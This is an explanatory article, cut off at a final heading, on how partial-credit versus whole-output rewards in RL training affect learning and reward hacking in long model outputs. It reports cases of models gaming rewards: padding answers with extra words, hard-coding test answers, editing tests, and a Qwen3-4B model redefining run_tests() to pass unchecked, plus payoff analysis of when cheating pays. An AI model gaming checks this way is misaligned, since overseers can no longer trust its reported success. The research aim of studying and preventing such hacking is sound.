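# Partial-credit and whole-output rewards and reward hacking in long model outputs

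## Two ways to reward a long output

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning give each of its answers a number called the reward, then adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A short answer, such as the result of a sum, is easy to score, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A long answer is harder to score because some parts can be right while others are wrong, and the developers have to combine their judgments of the parts into a single number.

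A *whole-output reward* is 1 if the entire output is correct and 0 otherwise. A *partial-credit reward* rises with the number or share of correct parts. If a chemist's biography makes ten factual claims and gets only her birthplace wrong, the whole-output reward is 0, the same as if all ten claims were fabricated, while a partial-credit reward equal to the share of correct claims is 0.9. Each separately checked part of an output is a *unit*, such as a factual claim in a biography, a test a program has to pass, a step of a derivation or an item on a grader's checklist. When k of n units are correct, the whole-output reward is 1 if k = n and 0 otherwise, and the simplest partial-credit reward is k/n.

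The choice between partial-credit and whole-output rewards affects how well the model learns and how much it can gain by cheating. There are sensible arguments that either one encourages more cheating, and these arguments depend on how training converts a reward into a change in the model.

### From a reward to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in any situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an episode as one complete response. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, when the model receives one number for the whole response. Partial credit usually takes this form too. Unless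 developers attach rewards to individual parts of the response, a score of 0.9 shows that the biography was mostly right but not which claim was wrong.

A *verifier* is a program or model that judges a unit or an entire output, for example by deciding whether the chemist's birthplace is correct. It can be a simple rule, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a program's tests. It can also be a reward model, trained to score outputs on examples labelled by people or other models, or a general language model acting as judge. A verifier makes a *false pass* when it accepts something wrong and a *false alarm* when it rejects something right. If it misses the error about the city, the biography's reward rises from 0 to 1 under the whole-output scheme and from 0.9 to 1 under the partial-credit scheme.

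Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used rule-based rewards. Their model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, earned reward for a correct final answer in mathematics or for code that did well on predefined test cases, plus an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each answer on that exam is one number, which counts as one unit, so we can infer little from this result about outputs with dozens of units.

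The algorithm behind that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the current policy writes a group of G outputs (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each output:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An output that beats the group's average has a positive advantage, and one that falls short has a negative advantage. The update adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to increase

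$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\, A_i$$

where the fraction compares the new probability of output oᵢ to question q with its old probability. The sum grows when outputs with positive advantages become more likely and outputs with negative ones less likely. Two brakes complete the method: a limit on how much credit a large change in that fraction can bring, and a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

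Suppose the policy writes four biographies of the chemist, with 10, 9, 7 and 6 true claims out of ten.

| True claims | Whole-output reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.26 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.63 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | −0.63 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −1.26 |

Partial credit makes the biography with the wrong city more likely. The whole-output reward makes it less likely, pushing it down exactly as hard as the biography with four errors. Without the flawless biography, every whole-output reward and every advantage would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from that question. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points to this weakness in training on hard reasoning problems, where most outputs in a group score 0 and the group provides little guidance. The problem gets worse as outputs lengthen and flawless ones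 become rarer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an advantage depends only on how an output compares with its peers, and that advantages are larger in groups where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 16 with one success, that success has an advantage of +3.87; with eight successes, each has +1. The same happens with partial credit. If fifteen biographies score 0.8 and one scores 0.9, the higher-scoring one also gets +3.87, whether the extra 0.1 came from a true claim or from a false one that passed the check.

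If the model happens to produce a cheating output that scores above the others in its group, training makes cheating a little more common in the next round. This is what it means for a policy to have an incentive to cheat, and it doesn't require the model to weigh honesty against fraud.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal footing. They compare two rewards: a proxy, the number that training actually uses, and the true reward, which would measure what the designers want. Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

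$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ would then increase the proxy reward but worsen performance on the real task. More loosely, reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how it is computed, without doing the intended task better.

Their example of a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean is a case of partial credit. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), though the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, the proxy would be safe. Equal credit per unit causes trouble when one unit matters more than several others together.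 In a biography, for example, a claim about who the subject was matters more than two claims about her hobbies.

A whole-output reward gives 1 for a clean house and 0 for anything less. It avoids that mistake if the robot always cleans the same rooms and the verifier is faultless, because it rewards only the best result. But a language model chooses its words partly by chance, and a whole-output reward can then favor the worse behavior. A robot that cleans all three rooms one day in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1, while one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen every day averages 0. By the owner's values, the second robot is far better, averaging 4.5 a day against 0.55.

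Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all stochastic policies are compared, a proxy reward is safe only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Both ways of rewarding a long output therefore fail this strict test in any realistic case, so it is more useful to compare how easily training finds a hack under each and how much reward the hack earns. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of safety conservative because it rules out a proxy if any change in policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, however unlikely training is to find that change.

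The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the goal is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on those points. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

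DeepMind (2020) classified the CoastRunners boat as an example of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for things it does on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. One form avoids this by rewarding the change in some measure of progress, so a loop back to the starting point earns nothing overall. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap. Partial credit for text falls somewhere between these cases. A program can earn credit only once for each test in a fixed list, but a model can always add another claim to a biography.

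*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. The flaw can be in the reward signal, as it was for the boat, or in the training environment, where the agent uses a glitch or a missing restriction to bypass the task. A coding agent that edits the tests instead of its program is an example of the second kind. Switching between whole-output rewards and partial credit changes only how much reward the agent gets from such a loophole and doesn't close it.

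Reward hacking also occurs in language models. Guo and colleagues trained a policy against a learned model of helpfulness, and its score rose over several hundred steps while its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell (supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training.

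The damage may extend beyond the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that harmless-looking shortcuts learned in training can generalise into deception and the gaming of oversight. In 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that it was working to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

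### Two opposed claims about partial credit

One claim is that partial credit lowers the incentive to cheat, because honest incomplete work earns something. If the biography with a perfect score, among the four above, contains an invented claim that the verifier missed, the whole-output reward reinforces only that biography, with an advantage of +1.73. The honest biography with nine true claims gets the same negative advantage as the worst one. Under partial credit, the dishonest biography's advantage falls to +1.26 and the honest one's rises to +0.63. Wang and colleagues call the underlying problem compression, meaning that a crude check gives very different behaviours the same score. A policy that can rarely finish a task honestly gets almost no reinforcement for trying, so if it finds a trick that fakes completion, training reinforces little else.

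The weak spot in this argument is that a perfect-looking fake still scores higher than good honest work. Partial credit only narrows the gap, and when all the honest outputs in a group have the same score, dividing by the standard deviation restores the fake's full advantage. The protection depends on honest outputs differing enough in quality that training can also reinforce the better ones.

The opposing claim is that partial credit raises the incentive to hack the reward, because the policy can exploit each unit separately. A biography with five false claims earns no whole-output reward unless all five get past the verifier, but with partial credit each one that does adds 0.1. Training can then reinforce small deceptions one by one, long before the policy could get a whole set of false claims past the verifier. It can also reinforce *padding*, the addition of easy or irrelevant units to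 raise the score. If the chemist's biography gains ten trivial true statements, its share of true claims rises from 9 in 10 to 19 in 20, and its partial-credit reward from 0.9 to 0.95, even though the city is still wrong. Its whole-output reward stays at 0.

A fixed set of tests prevents padding under partial credit because the policy no longer controls the number of units, but the verifier can still pass incorrect units. How much each reward encourages hacking then depends largely on how often the verifier errs, whether the policy can learn to trigger those errors on purpose, and how much of the task it can already do honestly. Suppose an output has ten equally weighted units. If the policy gets nine right, faking the tenth earns ten times as much under the whole-output reward as under partial credit. If it gets none right, faking one unit earns something only under partial credit.

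## How length changes each reward

The biography in the examples so far made ten claims, and many outputs that developers want to train on have several times as many units. Suppose that each of n units is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ correct}) = p^n, \qquad E[\text{share correct}] = p$$

The average share of correct units does not depend on length, but the chance of a flawless output falls with each added unit. The table uses p = 0.95 and also covers GRPO groups of eight outputs.

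| Units | Flawless outputs | Average share correct | Groups of eight where every whole-output reward is 0 | Groups of eight where every output has the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 2.9% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 95% | 53% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 95% | 0.0003% |

When all eight outputs in a group get the same reward, as in a group of biographies with none flawless, the policy learns nothing from that group. With outputs of 100 units, this happens in 19 groups out of 20 under a whole-output reward, even though the policy's typical output is 95% right. Under partial credit, some outputs still score higher than others in almost every group.

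A run with many idle groups can look like it is failing while the model is still learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem and a reward of 1 or 0. On roughly 70% of the training steps, every attempt scored 0 and the loss was exactly 0. Verma had drafted an order to stop the run before noticing that the other steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning steadily from them. Each problem had a single answer, so the idle groups came from difficulty rather than length, but length produces them in the same way. In a run that graded each output on a single all-or-nothing checklist, most groups also had identical rewards.

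One remedy is to discard groups whose outputs all receive the same reward and sample new ones, as Verma did in a later project. The extra generation this requires grows with output length. At 100 units, the policy has to write about 170 outputs on average to produce one without errors.

Real errors are not independent, so these figures somewhat overstate the problem. A model will get most claims right about a chemist it knows well and may get many wrong about an obscure one. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with p = 0.99, and half are hard, with p = 0.91. The average share of correct units is still 0.95, but at 100 units about 18% of outputs are flawless instead of 0.6%, and about half of all groups score nothing instead of 95%. Nearly all the groups that still provide a training signal come from the easy prompts, although the model has more to learn from the hard ones.

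### What one more correct unit is worth

Let pᵢ be the probability that unit i is correct. The expected rewards are

$$E[\text{partial}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad E[\text{whole}] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The gain from improving one unit is the derivative of each with respect to pᵢ:

$$\frac{\partial E[\text{partial}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial E[\text{whole}]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

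When the reward is an average over units, correcting one unit raises it by the same small amount whether or not the other units are correct. A whole-output reward rises only if all the other units are correct, so the expected gain from correcting one unit is the probability that they are. The next table compares the two gains for policies of different skill.

| Units | Average, any skill | Whole output, p = 0.8 | Whole output, p = 0.95 | Whole output, p = 0.99 |
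|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

For a policy that gets 99% of units right, fixing one unit in a 100-unit output raises the expected whole-output reward 37 times as much as it raises the per-unit average. At 95% accuracy, the whole-output reward gives the larger gain for outputs of up to 88 units, and the average gives the larger gain for longer ones. At 80%, the average already gives the larger gain at 20 units.

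One error barely lowers the averaged reward for a long output, but it eliminates a whole-output reward. A derivation with a hundred steps and one sign error in the middle earns 0.99 under the average, even if the error makes the final result useless.

The product formula also gives the policy the most incentive to improve the weakest unit. If nine units are 95% reliable and the tenth is 50% reliable, raising the tenth's success probability increases the expected reward by 0.63 times the gain, compared with 0.33 times for any of the others. Under the average, the multiplier is 0.1 for all ten, so the policy has no more incentive to fix the weak unit than to improve the ones it already does well.

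GRPO changes this comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. A long averaged output loses value per unit, but the scores in its group also bunch together, and the division stretches them out again. With independent units and a large group, the gap in average reward between outputs that get unit i right and outputs that get it wrong, measured in standard deviations, is

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{whole output: } \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p^n}{1-p^n}}$$

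Suppose each unit is correct with probability p = 0.95, and divide one unit's effect on the reward by the reward's standard deviation. Under the average, this ratio is 1.03 at 20 units and 0.46 at 100. Under the whole-output reward, it is 0.79 at 20 units and 0.08 at 100. Dilution under an average is milder in practice than 1/n suggests, because the ratio falls with the square root of the length. The whole-output reward also loses its advantage at 20 units, because the other nineteen units mostly determine whether the output scores 1 or 0, and their effect is noise when estimating the effect of unit i.

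### What the verifier's mistakes do

Now suppose the verifier sometimes makes mistakes, wrongly flagging each correct unit with probability 2%, independently of the others. A perfect 50-unit output passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so under a whole-output reward the verifier rejects about 64% of perfect outputs. It rejects 33% at 20 units and 87% at 100. If the reward is the average of the unit scores, a perfect output has an expected score of 0.98 at any length.

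In a group of eight perfect 50-unit outputs, verifier errors mean that on average only about three score 1 under the whole-output reward, and the other five score 0. With exactly three 1s, GRPO gives those outputs an advantage of +1.29 and the rest −0.77, so the update pushes the policy away from five perfect outputs. Averaging the unit scores has a similar problem when all eight outputs are perfect, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the trivial differences between 0.98 and 1.00. It works much better with a mixed group. An output with ten real errors scores about 0.78 if the verifier catches them all, well below the perfect outputs, but the whole-output reward gives it the same 0 as the five perfect outputs the verifier wrongly rejected.

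False alarms also increase the incentive to cheat. A policy that does the 50-unit task perfectly earns 0.36 on average from the whole-output reward. If some way of writing always satisfies the verifier, whether or not the content is true, switching to it raises the reward to 1. If the reward is the average over units, the same switch raises it by only 0.02. A strict verifier with occasional false alarms can therefore push a good policy toward writing whatever satisfies the verifier, and more strongly as outputs get longer.

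False passes work the other way as long as they are independent. Suppose the verifier accepts any given wrong unit 10% of the time and makes no false alarms. An output with w wrong units then earns 0.1ʷ, on average, from the whole-output reward. Under an average, each wrong unit adds 0.1/n. For 50-unit outputs the figures are these:

| Wrong units | Expected whole-output reward | Expected extra partial credit |
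|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.02 |

When one unit is wrong, getting it past the verifier raises the whole-output reward fifty times as much as it raises the average reward. With three or more wrong units, the expected gain is larger under the average reward, and by ten it is close to zero under the whole-output reward. A whole-output reward therefore protects well against outputs with many independent fabrications but poorly against outputs that are almost right.

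It is tempting to conclude that an average tilts the policy toward deceit, but for small changes to a single unit it doesn't. Let a be the false-alarm rate and b the false-pass rate. Unit i passes with probability

$$s_i = p_i(1-a) + (1-p_i)\,b$$

Raising the unit's real accuracy pᵢ increases sᵢ at the rate 1 − a − b, and raising b, the chance that a wrong version passes, increases it at the rate 1 − pᵢ. The effect on expected reward is these rates multiplied by 1/n under the average and by the product of the other sⱼ under the whole-output reward. Each scheme multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on the scheme. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, a percentage point of real accuracy adds about 18 times as much reward as a point of false-pass rate if the policy is right 95% of the time, but nearly the same amount if it is right 20% of the time. Weaker policies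 therefore have more reason to cheat under either scheme.

The schemes part ways when one trick works on many units at once. Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the verifier's errors are independent, and a single judge model that reads the whole output is a poor candidate for independence. A confident tone, or a string of official-looking citations, might carry every unit past it. Suppose that with probability c something of this kind makes the verifier accept all the wrong units, and that otherwise it errs independently. Then

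$$P(\text{all } w \text{ wrong units pass}) = c + (1-c)\,b^w$$

The second term shrinks with every extra wrong unit, but c stays the same. With b = 0.1 and five wrong units, independent errors let through one output in 100,000. If c is 0.01, about one in 100 gets through. Adding units to the checklist can't bring the rate below c, because the trick covers them too.

If the policy finds a trick that works every time, the protection is gone, and longer outputs increase the gain from the trick under the whole-output reward. At 100 units and p = 0.95, honest work has an expected reward of 0.006 under the whole-output reward and 0.95 under the average reward. The trick earns 1 under both, a gain of 0.994 under the whole-output reward and 0.05 under the average reward. GRPO's normalisation shrinks this difference without removing it, as in the group of four biographies.

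Shared errors do make false alarms less damaging. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct units, and these errors are all in the same outputs, say because the judge can't parse their layout, the verifier rejects 2% of perfect 50-unit outputs instead of the 64% it would reject if the errors were independent.

### When the policy chooses how much to write

All these calculations held n fixed. A policy writing a biography chooses n, and each reward gives it a different incentive to write more or less.

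Under a whole-output reward, adding a unit that is correct with probability x multiplies the expected reward by x, so it can never help. If each of a policy's claims is 95% likely to be correct, cutting a biography from twenty claims to five raises the chance that it is flawless from 36% to 77%. When the reward is the share of units that are correct, an extra unit helps if x is higher than the current share, so a policy can raise its reward by padding with trivial truths.

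Developers often try to prevent both problems by comparing the output with a reference list. *Precision* is the share of the output's items that appear in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's items that appear in the output. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score. If the output has m items, the reference has r, and k of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2k}{m + r}$$

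F1 penalises omissions and irrelevant extras, so it looks like a safe form of partial credit. But it is fairly generous to guesses. One more item changes the expected score from 2k/(m + r) to 2(k + x)/(m + r + 1), and a little algebra shows that this is an increase whenever

$$x > \frac{k}{m + r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If an output has an F1 of 0.5, adding any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right raises its expected F1. The policy can therefore increase its reward by including some guesses that are probably wrong.

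Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into a stronger form of this problem in *AffectGPT-R1*. Their model watches a video clip and names the emotions of the person in it, without a fixed vocabulary. The reward was an F1 score against a list of words written by human annotators. To avoid penalizing the model for writing "joyful" where the annotators had written "happy", the scoring merged synonyms, grouped specific emotions under broader ones, and dropped duplicates. It repeated this for five charts of emotions and averaged the results.

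Merging synonyms was sensible, but it opened a loophole. If the model has already named the right emotion, three more words for the same emotion leave m unchanged after merging, so they don't lower the reward. A word for a different emotion might match something else in the reference. During training, the model began producing long answers full of emotion words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read.

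Lian and colleagues tried three length penalties. Each one multiplies the F1 reward by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words than the reference does. With m words in the answer and r in the reference, and m > r, the factors are

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{m - r + 1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{r}{m}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log r}{\log m}$$

Words are now counted before any merging, so each synonym adds to the count. The table shows how each penalty affects a six-word answer when the reference has three words. The scores come from a later version of the work, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the runs with penalties three times.

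| Penalty | Factor for 6 words against 3 | Test score, single run | Test score, mean of three runs | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | not repeated | yes |
| P₃ | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 | no |
| P₂ | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 | no |
| P₁ | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 | no |

The model scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning, so all four versions improved greatly, and the penalties fixed the long answers while lowering the score by well under one point. Lian and colleagues recommend P₂ or P₃ because they found that P₁, the strictest penalty, degraded the reward. The repeated runs give no reason to prefer either of those two.

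The unpenalised model has the highest score in the table, but the test used the same synonym-merging F1 as the reward, so the score couldn't reveal the reward's flaw. The researchers noticed it only because the answers were visibly too long. Their tests on a related task, judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, hint at wider damage. With audio, video and text as input, the trained model did slightly worse than the original on all four sentiment datasets, scoring 79.39 against 81.30 on one of them. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model listing nuanced emotions where "positive" would do, and partly to the difference between the two tasks.

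P₃ is meant to be the most lenient of the penalty formulas, and it is when the reference has three words. But when the reference has only one word, log r is 0, so a second word in the answer reduces the reward to zero. Partial credit then becomes all-or-nothing for clips where the annotators agreed on one simple emotion.

### A search agent whose score held while its accuracy fell

The other case comes from Verma's later project, a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers factual questions using a search tool. Training with a reward only for correct answers had stalled, partly because the attempts in a group kept earning the same reward. Verma switched to an F1 score over the words of the answer, so that two imperfect answers could earn different rewards. This restored the training signal, but the agent still tended to answer from memory instead of searching.

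Verma then added four more terms to the reward:

$$\text{reward} = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

Grounding measures how well the answer's words match the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalise too many tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. The reward is the sum of its terms, so the agent can earn the grounding points and avoid the penalties even if its answer is wrong.

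At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, the training score was steady at about 0.50, but exact matches had dropped to about 19.9%. Other measures looked good, with about 88% grounding and roughly one query per question. At step 1302, the run collapsed into degenerate, overlong output. Verma suspected that the output length limit was cutting answers short and doubled the limit, but the collapse came back at step 1416.

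An agent can average an F1 of 0.50 without any exact matches. If the reference answer is one word and the agent always gives that word plus two others, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The average over many questions can therefore stay steady while the agent shifts from a mix of perfect and useless answers to many roughly correct ones. Graded overlap carries this risk, though it is hard to say how much of this decline it explains. Verma calls the reward an F1 reward in some chapters and a five-part sum in others, and mostly blames the extra terms, which the agent could earn without being correct. A separate run on F1 alone did no better. The agent began sending query after query, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600.

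The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. Early in the project, Verma compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, where chance can move a score near 50% by 16 points in either direction. Averaging over several datasets helps, but two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset scored the same best checkpoint at 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this discrepancy, which is about as large as the drop from 26.8% to 19.9%. A flat score with falling accuracy is plausible and fits the incentives, but the evidence comes from one run on a noisy measure.

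Verma's fix was to stop adding the behavioural terms and multiply them by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$\text{reward} = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here A is the weighted total of the four behavioural terms. The gate's value, F₁σ(F₁), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If good behaviour gives A = 0.4, the plain sum rewards a wrong answer with good behaviour 0.4 and a right one 1.4. With the gate, they earn 0 and 1.29. The agent therefore earns nothing for good behaviour unless its answer is at least partly right. This brings back a little of the whole-output reward's requirement that everything succeed together, without its empty groups.

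Verma reports that the gate ended the hacking but gives no before-and-after accuracy figure. In a comparison of reward designs, the version without the gate performed worse but did not collapse, so the evidence for the gate is weaker than the story of the collapse suggests. Verma also warns that the gate can shut off the behavioural terms entirely if the task is so hard that F1 is near 0 on almost every attempt.

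A is negative for an agent that wastes dozens of queries, and a gate of 0 cancels this penalty just as it cancels a bonus. An agent with a completely wrong answer therefore loses nothing for spamming the search tool, while one with a perfect answer receives 73% of the full penalty. The first term of the reward is the ungated F1, so the agent that pads the one right word with two others still gets 0.5 from that term.

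## Code rewards: all tests passed or a share of them

Verma's search agent could raise its score by adding words to its answer. Extra length alone can't raise a program's score when the score depends on a fixed list of tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with a known answer. Developers can reward the share of tests passed, or reward only programs that pass every test.

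In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that five collections of programming problems averaged between 51 and 100 tests per problem. If a program's results on these tests were independent, a whole-output reward would be almost useless. But the results are correlated, because a correct algorithm passes every test and a program that crashes on its first line fails them all. Whole-output rewards therefore still work for code with this many tests, though they would teach a model almost nothing about writing biographies with as many claims to check.

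### When cheating pays

If a problem has ten tests, and 20% of a policy's programs pass all ten while the rest pass five each, the programs pass 60% of the tests on average.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, describes two ways to cheat. An agent can edit the test files, or it can hard-code the test cases by writing the expected answers into the program instead of computing them.

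A model can disable the whole evaluation by editing the test files. If it does, it earns a reward of 1 under both schemes. Honest work earns an average of 0.2 under the whole-output reward and 0.6 under partial credit, so cheating raises the average reward by 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

Now suppose that developers catch a cheating program with probability d and give it 0. Cheating earns 1 − d on average, so if honest work earns h, honesty pays better when

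$$1 - d < h, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d > 1 - h$$

The developers have to catch more than 80% of cheats under the whole-output reward, but only 40% under partial credit. If they also subtract a fine f from the reward of each program they catch, the condition becomes d > (1 − h)/(1 + f). A fine of 1 lowers the two thresholds to 40% and 20%. Partial credit halves the required detection rate on this problem, whatever the fine.

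Hard-coding reverses the comparison. Suppose the problem statement shows three of the ten tests as examples, and a program recognises those three inputs and prints their known answers. It earns 0.3 under partial credit and nothing under the whole-output reward. An honest attempt at this problem earns more under partial credit, 0.6. But on a problem so hard that honest attempts pass only one test in ten, hard-coding earns three times as much as an honest attempt.

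A program can also print the three known answers and compute the rest. If its real solution would have passed each of those three tests with probability 0.6, printing the answers adds 3 × 0.4/10 = 0.12 to the expected partial credit. Under the whole-output reward, printing them helps only when the real solution would have failed at least one of the three and passed the other seven.

Some developers use a reward between the two. *RefineRL* (2026), a method for training models on competitive programming, counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result. The stated purpose of this reward is to give less credit for easy early tests and more for later ones. The next table applies the three rewards to the ten-test problem, assuming each failed program passes the first five tests.

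| Reward | Honest average | Gain from disabling the tests | Detection rate above which honesty pays | Reward for hard-coding the first three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all tests pass | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% | 0 |
| Share, squared | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.09 |
| Share | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.30 |

Squaring the share of tests passed makes hard-coding nearly worthless but increases the gain from disabling the tests. Any reward that depends only on that share has this tradeoff, because lowering the reward for passing some of the tests penalizes both hard-coded programs and honest but imperfect ones.

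GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which makes the choice between the two rewards matter less in some groups. Suppose one program in a group of ten disables the tests, two solve the problem honestly, and the other seven pass two, three, and so on up to eight of the ten tests. The program that disables the tests has an advantage of +1.53 under the whole-output reward and +1.23 under partial credit, a fall of a fifth. Without the division, its advantage would fall by half. Under partial credit, a hard-coded program that scores 0.3 in this group has an advantage of −1.23, so training makes it rarer. If the other nine programs fail every test, the same hard-coded program has an advantage of +3.

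Partial credit weakens the policy's incentive to attack the evaluation as a whole, which matters most when the policy can access the code that runs the tests. It also creates an incentive to fake passes on individual tests, which matters most when the problems are too hard for the policy and some of the answers are visible to it.

### An experiment with an exploit that disables the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a training environment around the exploit that earns full marks under both schemes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program. If the program defines its own run_tests(), the environment uses that version instead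 of the real one to compute the reward.

The model learned to exploit this without being told or previously trained to. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately without checking anything. Others printed results instead of comparing them, or checked only the easy examples from the problem statement.

A program earned 0.5 for compiling. The standard version of the reward added 3.0 if the program passed every test, and the dense version added 3.0 multiplied by the share of tests passed. Wong and colleagues trained each version for 400 steps with GRPO, with 16 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, and repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in a different order. They counted a run as hacking once programs that passed only because of the replaced function outnumbered correct ones, or if its share of correct answers fell below half of the original model's.

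Wong and colleagues say in their main text that the dense rewards "did not produce clear results", and their appendix explains why. Hacking became widespread slightly later under dense rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The delay came after the first hack rather than before it. Wong and colleagues attribute it to the first 50 hacks in a run having a lower average advantage under dense rewards, probably because partial credit had raised the average reward of the programs they were compared with. By the end of training, the policies hacked about as much under either reward, and their performance differed only slightly.

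The payoff calculation predicts this outcome. Without detection, d is 0, and cheating earns more than honest work under both schemes as long as honest work is imperfect. Partial credit weakens the incentive to cheat, but the policy still ends up cheating.

The experiment did not test whether dense rewards made hard-coding the three examples more common. Wong and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it replaced run_tests(), so one that left the function alone and hard-coded the examples would have been counted as an ordinary wrong answer.

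Dense rewards brought one new failure. In two runs, one with the loophole and one without it, the outputs suddenly grew until every one hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that under partial credit, in a group of poor answers to a hard problem, a partly correct program could end up with a worse advantage than a long, meaningless one, so training favoured the meaningless one. None of their runs with whole-output rewards and no monitor collapsed. Two collapses are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere, though Verma's search agent also collapsed into overlong output under a graded reward.

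### Easier problems did more than partial credit

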